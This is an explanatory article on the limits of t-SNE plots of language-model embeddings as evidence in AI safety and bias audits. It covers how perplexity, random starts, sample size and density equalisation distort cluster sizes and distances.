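# Can t-SNE plots of embeddings support safety audits of language models?

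## What is a plot of embeddings, and what are auditors asked to believe from it?

A plot of embeddings is a scatter plot in which each point stands for one piece of text, such as a prompt typed into a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, called embeddings. A projection method reduces each list to two numbers, which set the point's position, and texts with similar lists should end up near each other. One of the most widely used projection methods is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. Its plots often show texts in neat coloured clusters, and researchers who test language models for safety or bias now include them in their reports, often as evidence. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) called t-SNE "really useful" but wrote their guide, *How to Use t-SNE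 Effectively*, to prevent common misreadings.

### Embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a text. Each number is a coordinate, so an embedding of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. This is called the original space, where the embeddings lie before any projection. The information is in where a text lies relative to other texts, since a single coordinate rarely means anything by itself.

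Auditors can get embeddings from an encoder, a model they use only to turn texts into vectors, which is often separate from the model under audit. They can also take embeddings from inside the audited model. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called a hidden state.

Researchers differ in which hidden state they choose to use. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect harmful prompts, uses the final hidden state at the prompt's last token, which in LLaMA-3.1-8B gives 4,096 numbers per prompt. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the final layer's hidden states instead. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the final layer at two moments, just before the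 model begins to reason and just before it begins to answer, so its 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts give 1,200 embeddings in four groups. Readers can't tell which method the researchers used if a caption mentions only "embeddings of the prompts."

The choice between encoder and hidden state matters more. If an encoder places prompts in one dialect far from prompts in another, the audited chatbot may or may not separate them too. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) warns that turning texts into vectors with a ready-made model brings that model's biases into the data. Hidden states avoid this problem, but an auditor needs access to the model's internals to get them. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Embedding Bias Analysis* notes that this rules out closed commercial models.

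### Distance, neighbours and clusters

Two measures of distance are common. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many coordinates:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Cosine distance ignores how long the vectors are and depends only on the angle between them:

1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The two measures can disagree about which texts are alike. Take three toy embeddings, A = (1, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 1). By Euclidean distance A is 2 from B and about 1.4 from C, so C is its nearest neighbour. By cosine distance A is 0 from B and 1 from C, so now B is. (If the analyst first rescales every embedding to length one, the disagreement disappears and both measures rank neighbours identically.)

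A point's nearest neighbours are the points at the smallest distances from it. Analysts usually fix how many to count, say ten. A cluster is a set of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, though there is no agreed definition more precise than that. A group, by contrast, is a set of points that share a label, such as the gender of a job applicant or the type of harm in a prompt, regardless of position. Most plots in audits colour the points by group so that readers can see whether the groups match the clusters.

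The silhouette score puts a number on that impression. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and it runs from −1 to 1. For a single prompt the sum might go as follows:

- average distance to the other prompts in its own group: a = 2
- average distance to the prompts in the nearest other group: b = 5
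- silhouette score: s = (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6

If the two distances were swapped, the score would be −0.6, and the prompt would seem to belong with the other group. A dataset's score is the average over all its points. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak, but high scores are hard to reach in hundreds of dimensions because distances between points tend to become similar. An analyst can also compute the score from positions in the plot instead of from the embeddings. The two results may differ greatly, so a silhouette score in an audit is hard to interpret unless the report states which of the two it used.

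### From hundreds of dimensions to two

A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve every distance among points in 768 dimensions, so each projection method distorts some of them. For a plot, PCA (principal component analysis) projects the points onto the two directions in which the data vary most. MDS (multidimensional scaling) arranges the points so that all their pairwise distances match the originals as closely as possible. t-SNE prioritises keeping near neighbours close together over preserving larger distances. UMAP, a related method from 2018, works similarly but pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters are usually tighter.

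De Bodt and colleagues compared t-SNE, UMAP, PCA and MDS on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers. t-SNE and UMAP produced many clusters that matched recognisable topics, such as video games or mathematics. PCA and MDS produced a blur. The first two PCA directions captured only 6.6% of the variation in the data, and the original distances were all so similar that they gave MDS almost no information to use.

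In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) sorted the uses of such plots into seven tasks and used earlier benchmarks and user studies to determine which methods suit each task. t-SNE and UMAP suit three of them: finding a point's neighbours, spotting outliers and identifying clusters. For judging how separable labelled groups are, how dense a cluster is, or how far apart points or clusters lie, Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA or MDS. But PCA and MDS blurred the Wikipedia paragraphs, so switching to them will often not help an auditor. De Bodt and colleagues advise analysts to run any classification or clustering on higher-dimensional data and to keep the two-dimensional plot for exploring and communicating.

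### Audits and their readers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit can involve evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, and verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. In a safety audit, auditors look for harm. Brundage and colleagues want them to cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction.

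Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators read the full audit report, while outsiders get a summarised or redacted version. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing a model, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to inform purchasing, investment and insurance as well. An insurer considering an AI company would probably see any plot without the embeddings used to make it, and so could not recompute the plot.

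Demand for such work is rising. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors also have no settled method to use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

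A bias audit tests whether a system treats or represents groups of people differently. New York City requires one every year for software that substantially helps employers choose among job candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the minimum audit. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects, or how highly it scores, people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio by dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish a summary, but the law does not require them to act on it. These calculations do not require embeddings. Auditors use embeddings to examine how a model represents people rather than whom it selects, and the Alan Turing Institute describes dimensionality reduction and clustering as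 part of this technique.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, to find failures before users or attackers do. A red-teaming report records what the testers tried and what went wrong, and developers use it to decide what to fix and whether to release the model. Thousands of prompts are hard to summarise in prose, so a map of them is a natural thing to include.

### Finding something to test, or supporting a finding

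Statisticians distinguish exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns nobody had thought of, from confirmatory analysis, which tests a stated hypothesis. De Bodt and colleagues consider these plots exploratory. The 21 co-authors have little reason to be hostile to such plots, since they include Leland McInnes, who co-created UMAP. Their argument starts from the fact that any two-dimensional picture loses information. People still immediately see nearby dots as belonging together, and that impression is hard to shake even when it is wrong. A pattern in a plot is therefore a reason to run a test, and the test has to be independent of the plot. They conclude that a two- or three-dimensional picture should not support "definitive scientific statements about the data".

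They also defend the plots against critics who compare them to reading tea leaves and would drop them. They have used plots to find clusters of retracted papers, and plots have also revealed duplicated samples and wrong labels. A published plot lets readers examine the data themselves, which few would do with the raw data. Clustering algorithms, which are criticized less, also involve subjective choices and arguably distort the data more.

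Suppose an auditor plots a chatbot's replies, notices a small, separate cluster of refusals, reads them and finds that most of the prompts mention a disability. This is exploration, and the plot is useful for it. The auditor then writes several hundred new prompts in pairs, one mentioning a disability and one not, and compares the refusal rates. Those rates are the evidence for the finding. If the auditor skips this second step and presents the cluster as proof, the plot is being used as confirmatory evidence even though nobody has checked whether the pattern would turn up again.

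An analyst who tries several settings and colourings and keeps the clearest picture has in effect run many tests and reported one. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) links this risk to confident but unsupported conclusions. Its example is a project to sequence a million American genomes, which drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race, because the plot's crisp clusters were an artefact of the method. Peer review does not reliably catch such problems. Of the 136 visual analytics papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE, and more than 40% of the 136 gave no specific reason for their choice of method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve those distances. Neither review looked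 at audits, but audit teams are unlikely to do much better than visualisation specialists.

### Five kinds of claim

People use these plots to support fairly few claims. The audit sentences below are invented, and the last column gives what would have to be true of the texts or their embeddings for each claim to hold, whatever the plot looks like.

| Claim | Invented audit sentence | What has to be true |
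|---|---|---|
| Two groups are separate | "Harmful and harmless prompts occupy distinct regions, so the model tells them apart." | Some boundary in the original space divides the groups with few errors, on new prompts too |
| A group is tight or spread out | "Replies to older users form a compact cluster, which indicates stereotyped answers." | Distances within that group are smaller than within comparable groups |
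| Two groups are close or far apart | "Prompts that mention migrants lie next to prompts about crime, which indicates a biased association." | The two groups are closer to each other than either is to suitable comparison groups |
| A test set covers the space | "The 2,000 attack prompts fill the map, so testing was comprehensive." | Few realistic attacks lie far from every prompt in the test set |
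| There are no unusual cases | "No reply lies outside the main clusters, so the sample contains no anomalous behaviour." | No reply is far from its nearest neighbours in the original space, and anomalous behaviour would put it there |

*HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful model outputs, makes the first two claims when it describes some harm categories in a t-SNE plot as "tight, well-separated clusters" and others as more dispersed. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) makes the first claim about harmful and safe prompts. The Alan Turing Institute suggests using embedding analysis to check whether a face recognition system clusters some demographic groups more tightly, which it links to easier discrimination, or disperses them, which it links to easier misidentification. It also suggests checking whether ethnicity or gender lies near creditworthiness in the embeddings of loan applications.

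Jeon and colleagues list tasks for such plots, and they judge t-SNE and UMAP unsuitable for the ones that correspond to the claims about separation, tightness and distance. Their list does not include coverage, which is an odd thing to read off a plot because it concerns prompts that nobody has written yet. The list does include finding outliers, and they rate t-SNE and UMAP well for it. But that rating is for how well a plot helps people find outliers, and an auditor who reports that there are none is relying on the plot to show every outlier.

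## How does t-SNE place the points, and how much does perplexity change the picture?

t-SNE works from two tables of numbers. The first gives, for every pair of texts, how strongly the two count as neighbours in the original space. The second gives the same for their dots in the plot. Each number in these tables is an affinity. t-SNE computes the first table once, starts the dots off in a small heap, and then moves them step by step so that the second table comes to resemble the first. It never compares the distances themselves. The analyst's most important setting is the perplexity, which fixes roughly how many neighbours count for each point.

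### Affinities in the original space

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, turn distances into affinities with a Gaussian, or bell curve. For each point i, the algorithm centres a Gaussian on that point and gives every other point j a weight equal to the height of the curve at j. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

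Here xᵢ is the embedding of text i, the sum runs over every point k except i, and σᵢ (sigma) is the width of the curve. A narrow curve gives nearly all the weight to the few closest points, and a wide one spreads the weight over many.

Each point has its own sigma, because a width that suits a dense region would leave a point in a sparse region with hardly any neighbours. The analyst doesn't set these widths directly. Instead, the analyst picks one perplexity for the whole dataset, and the algorithm searches at each point for the sigma that produces it. The definition is

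Perp = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the weight is spread. Perplexity is 10 when ten points share the weight equally and lower when they share it unequally. Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours.

A wider curve always means a higher perplexity, so t-SNE can find sigma by trying a value, widening the curve if the perplexity is too low, narrowing it if the perplexity is too high, and repeating. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that each point has exactly one best-fitting sigma for any given perplexity from 1 up to one less than the number of points.

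A dataset of three points is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that the other two lie at distances 1 and 2 from the point in question, and try sigma = 1:

- weight of the nearer point: exp(−1²/2) ≈ 0.607
- weight of the farther point: exp(−2²/2) ≈ 0.135
- affinities: 0.607 / 0.742 ≈ 0.82 and 0.135 / 0.742 ≈ 0.18
- entropy: 0.82 × 0.29 + 0.18 × 2.45 ≈ 0.69 bits
- perplexity: 2^0.69 ≈ 1.6

The point has two neighbours, but the farther one has so little weight that the perplexity, or effective number of neighbours, is 1.6. At sigma = 2, the affinities would be 0.59 and 0.41 and the perplexity would be almost 2. At sigma = 0.5, the nearer neighbour would have more than 99% of the weight and the perplexity would be barely above 1.

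If both distances double, to 2 and 4, and the perplexity stays at 1.6, the search gives sigma = 2 and the affinities are again 0.82 and 0.18. The later steps use only the affinities, so t-SNE treats the spread-out neighbourhood exactly like the compact one. This is why the size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to its size in the original space.

One more step completes the first table. The affinity of j for i usually differs from that of i for j. An isolated point has a nearest neighbour like any other point, but that neighbour may have plenty of closer company. t-SNE averages the two values:

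pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of points, so that the whole table adds up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this over a simpler formula with a single sigma for everyone because of outliers. Under the simpler formula an outlier has a tiny affinity with every other point, so its dot could go almost anywhere without affecting the result. The averaging guarantees each point a share of more than 1/2n. It also means that even the strangest text in a dataset has neighbours pulling on its dot.

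### The crowding problem

t-SNE's predecessor, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), uses a Gaussian to fill the second table as well as the first, and the dots in its plots tend to crowd together in the middle.

A flat plot has too little room at middle distances. In ten dimensions the volume of a ball grows with the tenth power of its radius, so the region between distance 1 and distance 2 from a point has 1,023 times the volume of the region within distance 1. In a plot, the ring between 1 and 2 has only three times the area of the disc inside it. If the near neighbours are in the right place, most of the moderately distant points end up much too far away. SNE pulls each pair of dots that is too far apart together very weakly, but there are so many such pairs that their combined pull crushes the dots towards the centre and closes the gaps between clusters.

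Van der Maaten and Hinton's solution was to use a different curve in the plot, a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where yᵢ is the position of dot i, and the sum runs over all pairs. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly. At a distance of 5 its height is about 0.04, whereas SNE's Gaussian has dropped to about a hundred-billionth. A small affinity therefore corresponds to a much larger distance in the plot.

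The three-point example shows how much larger the distance in the plot has to be. With sigma still at 1 and the nearest neighbour at distance 1 in the plot, a farther neighbour has to go where the ratio of its affinity to the nearest neighbour's is the same as in the original space.

| Distance in the original space | Affinity relative to the nearest neighbour | Distance in the plot with a Gaussian | Distance in the plot with Student-t |
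|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 2.2 | 10.4 |

A point three times as far away as the nearest neighbour is drawn more than ten times as far away. The figures would differ in a real plot, where thousands of pairs affect one another's placement, but t-SNE would still stretch moderate distances. It is designed to do this, so some of the white space that makes its clusters look distinct comes from the choice of curve.

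### Moving the dots

To measure how badly the two tables disagree, t-SNE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This is the loss, which t-SNE minimizes. It would be zero if the tables matched perfectly. It penalizes separating true neighbours more than placing dissimilar texts close together. For example, a pair of true neighbours with p = 0.10 whose dots are so far apart that q = 0.01 adds 0.10 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 to the loss. If the values are swapped, so that two dissimilar texts with p = 0.01 have dots close enough that q = 0.10, the pair contributes 0.01 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.02. This error still raises the total loss, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others, but the increase is small. The Student-t curve reduces this imbalance by strongly repelling dissimilar points whose dots are close, but it doesn't remove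 it.

The algorithm reduces the loss by gradient descent, which means working out the direction in which each dot should move to lower the loss fastest, moving every dot a little, and starting again. The gradient for dot i is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

The gradient in t-SNE is similar in form to the one in SNE, which Van der Maaten and Hinton compare to a set of springs. If p is larger than q, two dots are too far apart and the spring between them pulls them together, and if q is larger, it pushes them apart. Most pairs of texts are not near neighbours and have a p close to zero, so a few dots pull on each dot while nearly all the rest push it away.

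The dots start at random positions very close to the centre. For the first 50 of their 1,000 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p by 4, which they call early exaggeration. This makes clusters contract early and leaves empty space for them to move past one another. A factor of 12 is now typical, according to the *Parameter guide* for openTSNE, a widely used software package.

The same guide describes leaving some exaggeration on for the rest of the run. Its example shows 1.3 million mouse brain cells plotted twice, once normally and once with an exaggeration factor of 4 kept on to the end. The second plot has denser, more clearly separated clusters, although the data are identical. An auditor could use this setting to make two groups of prompts look more distinct, and few readers of the audit report would know to ask about it.

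t-SNE can also show groups that really exist in the data. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran it on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and the ten digits separated almost perfectly, even though they used the labels only to colour the dots. In a variant that used all 60,000 images to compute the affinities, they also tested a classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour. Its error rate was 5.75% with the original pixels and 5.13% with positions in the plot. For these images, at least, the plot lost very little of the information about which digit each one showed.

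### What perplexity changes

Van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that SNE is "fairly robust" to changes in perplexity and gave 5 to 50 as typical values. They used 40 for all their t-SNE plots. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tested this advice on artificial datasets with known structure.

"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" begins with a simple dataset of two well-separated clusters in two dimensions. At perplexities between 5 and 50, the plots showed both clusters, though with very different shapes. At 2, the plot mostly showed small local variations. At 100, the clusters merged because the perplexity was no longer smaller than the number of points, and the software did not work properly.

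Another of their datasets was 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, so it had no structure to find. At perplexity 2, the plot still seemed to show dramatic clusters. They note that if you were tuning perplexity to bring out structure, you "might think you'd hit the jackpot". In the spring picture, each dot at perplexity 2 is pulled noticeably by only about two others. Some points in any random sample happen to lie slightly closer together than others, and t-SNE gathers these into little groups while repulsion between the dots pushes the groups apart.

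At perplexity 30 the same points formed a surprisingly even cloud, which is a fair picture of the data. Points from a Gaussian in 100 dimensions lie close to the surface of a sphere, with roughly equal spaces between them. Wattenberg and colleagues consider the plot more accurate than any linear projection, such as PCA.

A higher perplexity is not always better, however. Another test used 75 tightly packed points in the middle of 75 widely scattered ones, in 50 dimensions. At perplexity 30, the plot correctly showed one group inside the other, although the inner group looked far too large. At perplexity 50, the outer points formed a ring, and someone who saw only that plot could easily have taken them for a one-dimensional structure. In a test with two linked loops in three dimensions, the loops looked completely separate at low perplexities, and the connection between them appeared only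 at high ones.

Real data behave similarly. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) used t-SNE on two sets of mouse cells, and small perplexities produced many spurious sub-clusters in both. The study gives each point a singularity score, and a high score is a sign of spurious structure. As perplexity rose, the highest scores fell quickly and then levelled off, and the study recommends a perplexity near where they level off. If a plot of harmful replies had the same problem, an auditor might report subtypes of harm that do not exist.

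Published advice about what perplexity to use is inconsistent. Two Six Technologies, a technology company, tested many combinations of settings and found that the best perplexity for a dataset was most likely between 2 and 16, a range that includes the value at which random noise forms clumps. The openTSNE guide suggests about 500 for a dataset of 10,000 points when the aim is to show large-scale structure. Although the two recommendations have different aims, an auditor could find a source to justify almost any perplexity.

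An objective score doesn't fully settle which perplexity to use either. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) plotted 864 cells from three people, with 500 numbers per cell, 20 times at each perplexity. It scored the plots for trustworthiness, which is high when neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the original space. The best perplexity was 40 in one experiment and 50 in another, although in theory it should have been the same. The study attributes the difference to the randomness of t-SNE.

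### The same perplexity in a larger sample

Most software sets perplexity to 30 by default, but the same setting shows structure at very different scales depending on the size of the dataset. In a dataset of 100 points, 30 neighbours are nearly a third of the data, so the affinities reflect much of the overall layout. In a dataset of 10,000 points, they are 0.3% of the data, and t-SNE puts practically no weight on the other points.

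If the data fill d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance sigma of any given point is proportional to n × σ^d. To keep that number fixed as n grows, sigma has to shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d). It shrinks more slowly in data that vary in more directions. With a hundred times as many points, sigma becomes ten times smaller if d = 2, but only about 37% smaller if d = 10.

Murray and Pickarski (2024), in *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE*, split the loss into attraction and repulsion terms, where only the attraction term depends on sigma. As the sample grows and sigma shrinks, the attraction fades towards zero while the repulsion remains, so the best layout keeps expanding and never settles. They prove this for an averaged version of the loss and suspect that it also holds for the real one. The result applies even if the perplexity rises with the sample size,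 provided that it rises more slowly. They propose a rescaled version of t-SNE that strengthens the attraction to compensate, and show that its loss approaches a stable limit.

This is unusual for a statistical method. More data normally bring an estimate closer to a fixed answer, but t-SNE may have no fixed picture to approach.

The remedy within ordinary t-SNE would be to raise the perplexity along with the sample size. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024) concludes that perplexity has to be proportional to n − 1 for sigma to stay stable. An analyst who used 30 for 1,000 prompts would then need about 3,000 for 100,000 prompts. Computing time grows with perplexity. In openTSNE's example, going from 30 to 500 lengthened the run from about a minute and a half to six minutes. There is also an upper limit. *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity* (2017) reports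 that the plot usually turns into a featureless blob if the perplexity equals the number of points.

Suppose an auditor plots 1,000 attack prompts at the default setting, and a year later plots 50,000 the same way. The second plot has many more small islands. The attackers may have become more inventive, but the cause could also be that each prompt's effective neighbourhood shrank from 3% of the data to 0.06%. To separate the two explanations, the auditor could plot a random 1,000 of the new prompts at the same setting.

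### Starting positions, repeated runs and early stopping

The t-SNE loss has many local minima, which are layouts that no small movement of the dots can improve. Gradient descent stops at one of them, and which one depends on where the dots started. If the starting positions are random, the software generates them from a number called the random seed, so the final layout depends on the seed. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged this as a major weakness, but found that the quality of the result varied little from run to run.

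t-SNE runs of similar quality can produce different pictures. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop tied in three dimensions. At perplexity 2, two runs gave a circle, which keeps the loop closed, and the other three broke the loop, each in a different way. At perplexity 50, all five plots looked the same apart from rotations and reflections. So the variation between runs depends on the perplexity.

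The starting positions of the points can change the overall shape of a t-SNE plot. An earlier comparison had found that UMAP preserves the large-scale layout of cell data better than t-SNE and gives more consistent plots. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman pointed out that t-SNE had started from random positions in that comparison, while UMAP had started from a rough map of the data made by another method, Laplacian eigenmaps. They first tested both algorithms on 7,000 points around a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. Both recovered the circle when t-SNE started from a PCA projection and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps.

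They then repeated the earlier comparison on the same three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, trying both kinds of start for each algorithm. The first measure in the table is the correlation between distances in the original space and distances in the plot. The second is the correlation between cells' positions in a plot of a random subsample and their positions in a plot of the full data. The ranges cover the three datasets.

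| Method and start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

The points' starting positions made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. Kobak and Linderman explain that gradient descent pulls close neighbours together but is hardly influenced by the overall arrangement, so the starting arrangement tends to survive. They recommend an informative starting arrangement as the default for both algorithms.

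That advice probably helps less for language models than it does for the circle. A PCA start can pass on only the structure in the first two PCA directions, which may be very little for embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The table also shows that a plot can be highly reproducible without being accurate. In one dataset, t-SNE with a PCA start reproduced its layout with a correlation of 0.92, but its distances matched the original distances with a correlation of only 0.28.

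*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, with identical settings. On a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run. On three-dimensional random noise, the plots were nearly identical, but they all showed denser and emptier patches that did not exist in the distribution the noise was drawn from. An auditor who gets the same picture from several seeds has ruled out the seed as the cause of a pattern, but the pattern may still be an accident of the sample.

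Stopping t-SNE too early can also distort the plot. Wattenberg and colleagues interrupted runs on their two simple clusters after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps and got clusters that looked like lines or even single points. Their runs were stable by 5,000 steps. No fixed number of steps is enough for every dataset, so the practical advice is to continue until the points stop moving, and to suspect that a run stopped too early if the shapes look pinched. The size of each step matters too. By default, openTSNE sets it to the number of points divided by the exaggeration factor, so larger datasets take larger steps.

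Before running t-SNE, van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce the data to 30 dimensions in all their experiments, which saves time and removes some noise. It also removes anything that doesn't show up in the 30 directions of greatest variation. If a chatbot's replies vary mostly by topic and length, a subtle difference in how it addresses men and women could be lost at this step, and no t-SNE setting could recover it.

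The user also chooses how to measure distance. openTSNE's tutorial *Preserving global structure* starts with a standard t-SNE plot in which the points of one group lie at both the top and the bottom. Switching to cosine distance alone doesn't fix this, but starting from a PCA layout brings the group closer together, and doing both works better still. These plots could be judged because it was already known which points belonged together, whereas an audit often has to find out whether the groups belong together.

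### Showing one plot out of many

An auditor who tries every combination of five perplexities, ten seeds and two distance measures makes 100 plots of the same texts, and the report will probably contain one of them. If the auditor chose that plot because it showed the expected groups most clearly, its clarity is partly a result of having 100 plots to choose from.

Suppose two groups of replies don't really differ, but any single plot has a 5% chance of showing them apart. With 20 independent plots, the chance that at least one shows them apart is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Plots of the same texts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. The 5% is made up, though, and nobody knows the real rate for a given dataset unless they measure it.

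Van der Maaten and Hinton addressed this objection in a footnote. They thought picking the best of several runs was "not nearly as problematic" as picking the model that scores highest on a test set, because a visualisation is meant to show the structure of the data at hand and doesn't have to generalise to new data. This seems right for exploration, where an auditor loses little by looking at 100 plots and following up the most interesting one. But an audit finding is nearly always about more than the data at hand. "The model treats these two groups differently" is a claim about replies the model has yet to give, so the footnote's argument doesn't apply to it.

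How the auditor picks the plot also matters. *The GALAH survey* (2017), an astronomy paper, repeats the common advice to run t-SNE many times and keep the plot with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence. This rule ignores the colours of the dots, so it doesn't favour plots that support the auditor's hypothesis. It only works between runs at the same perplexity, because a different perplexity changes the table of affinities that the divergence is measured against. The divergence is also a poor measure of the overall arrangement, as Kobak and Linderman's knotted circle suggests. *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity* extends the idea to choosing the perplexity, with a score that a computer can optimise without anyone looking at the plots. Either rule leaves the auditor less room to choose a favourable picture than judging by eye does.

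Readers usually can't tell how the settings for a t-SNE plot were chosen. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that papers generally named their software but not settings such as perplexity. In most cases the researchers had used the default, but the review notes that some may have picked the settings that best fitted their hypotheses. If an audit report omits the settings, readers can't tell whether the plot is the first one the auditor made or the best of 100.

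## Do the size of a cluster and the distance between clusters mean anything?

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is almost no guide to how varied its texts are, and the distance between two clusters is usually a poor guide to how different they are. Better settings help only partly, because the table of affinities that t-SNE uses to place the points already lacks most of this information. An auditor who wants to claim that one group is tighter than another, or that two groups are close together, therefore needs evidence from outside the plot.

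### Why t-SNE evens out cluster sizes

In the worked example, a point had neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and doubling both distances left its affinities unchanged. Multiplying every distance from a point by any factor c has the same result, because sigma is also multiplied by c and c cancels out of the formula. So a point with neighbours at distances 10 and 20 gets a sigma of 10 and the same affinities. Suppose a dataset contains two groups that are far apart and have the same internal arrangement, except that one is ten times as spread out. Their affinities are the same, so t-SNE has no information for drawing them at different sizes.

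In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to plot two Gaussian clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other. The clusters looked about the same size in the plots. The original points had only two dimensions, so the loss of dimensions can't explain the result. t-SNE expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones by design, an effect known as density equalisation.

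The effect also appears within a cluster. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two parallel lines of 75 points each, the lines curved slightly outwards because t-SNE magnified the middle, where points have less empty space around them than at the ends. In their test with one group inside another, the inner group was 50 times as tight as the outer one, but t-SNE made it look far too large.

The area of a cluster depends mostly on how many texts it contains. Every text has the same effective number of neighbours, and t-SNE uses a curve of the same width around every dot, so the dots have roughly similar spacing across the plot and a group with more dots takes up more room.

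In *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021) found this pattern in 41,861 immune cells from the tumours and blood of seven lung cancer patients. In the t-SNE plot, 2,861 neutrophils (a kind of white blood cell) from tumours took up much less space than 9,217 neutrophils from blood, although the two groups seemed about equally varied. T cells, the most numerous type in the tumours, took up more space than their variety justified. In a simulation, the researchers sampled one region of a point cloud more heavily without changing its size, and both t-SNE and UMAP gave that region extra space.

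This could easily mislead a bias audit. Suppose an auditor plots 5,000 replies to younger users and 500 to older users, and the two sets are equally varied. The replies to older users would probably fill about a tenth as much area as the others, and a reader might conclude that the chatbot gives older people stereotyped answers. Minority groups often have the fewest texts in a dataset, so the error would tend to make those groups look uniform.

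The auditor could plot 500 replies from each group instead. That would remove the false difference, but the plot still wouldn't show how much the replies in each group vary. The two clusters would be about the same size even if the replies to older users really were more alike.

### What den-SNE and densMAP put back

Narayan and colleagues developed den-SNE and densMAP, versions of t-SNE and UMAP that do show differences in spread. Both rely on the local radius, which is roughly the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbours. With a plain average, the two points in the example above would have local radii of 1.5 and 15.

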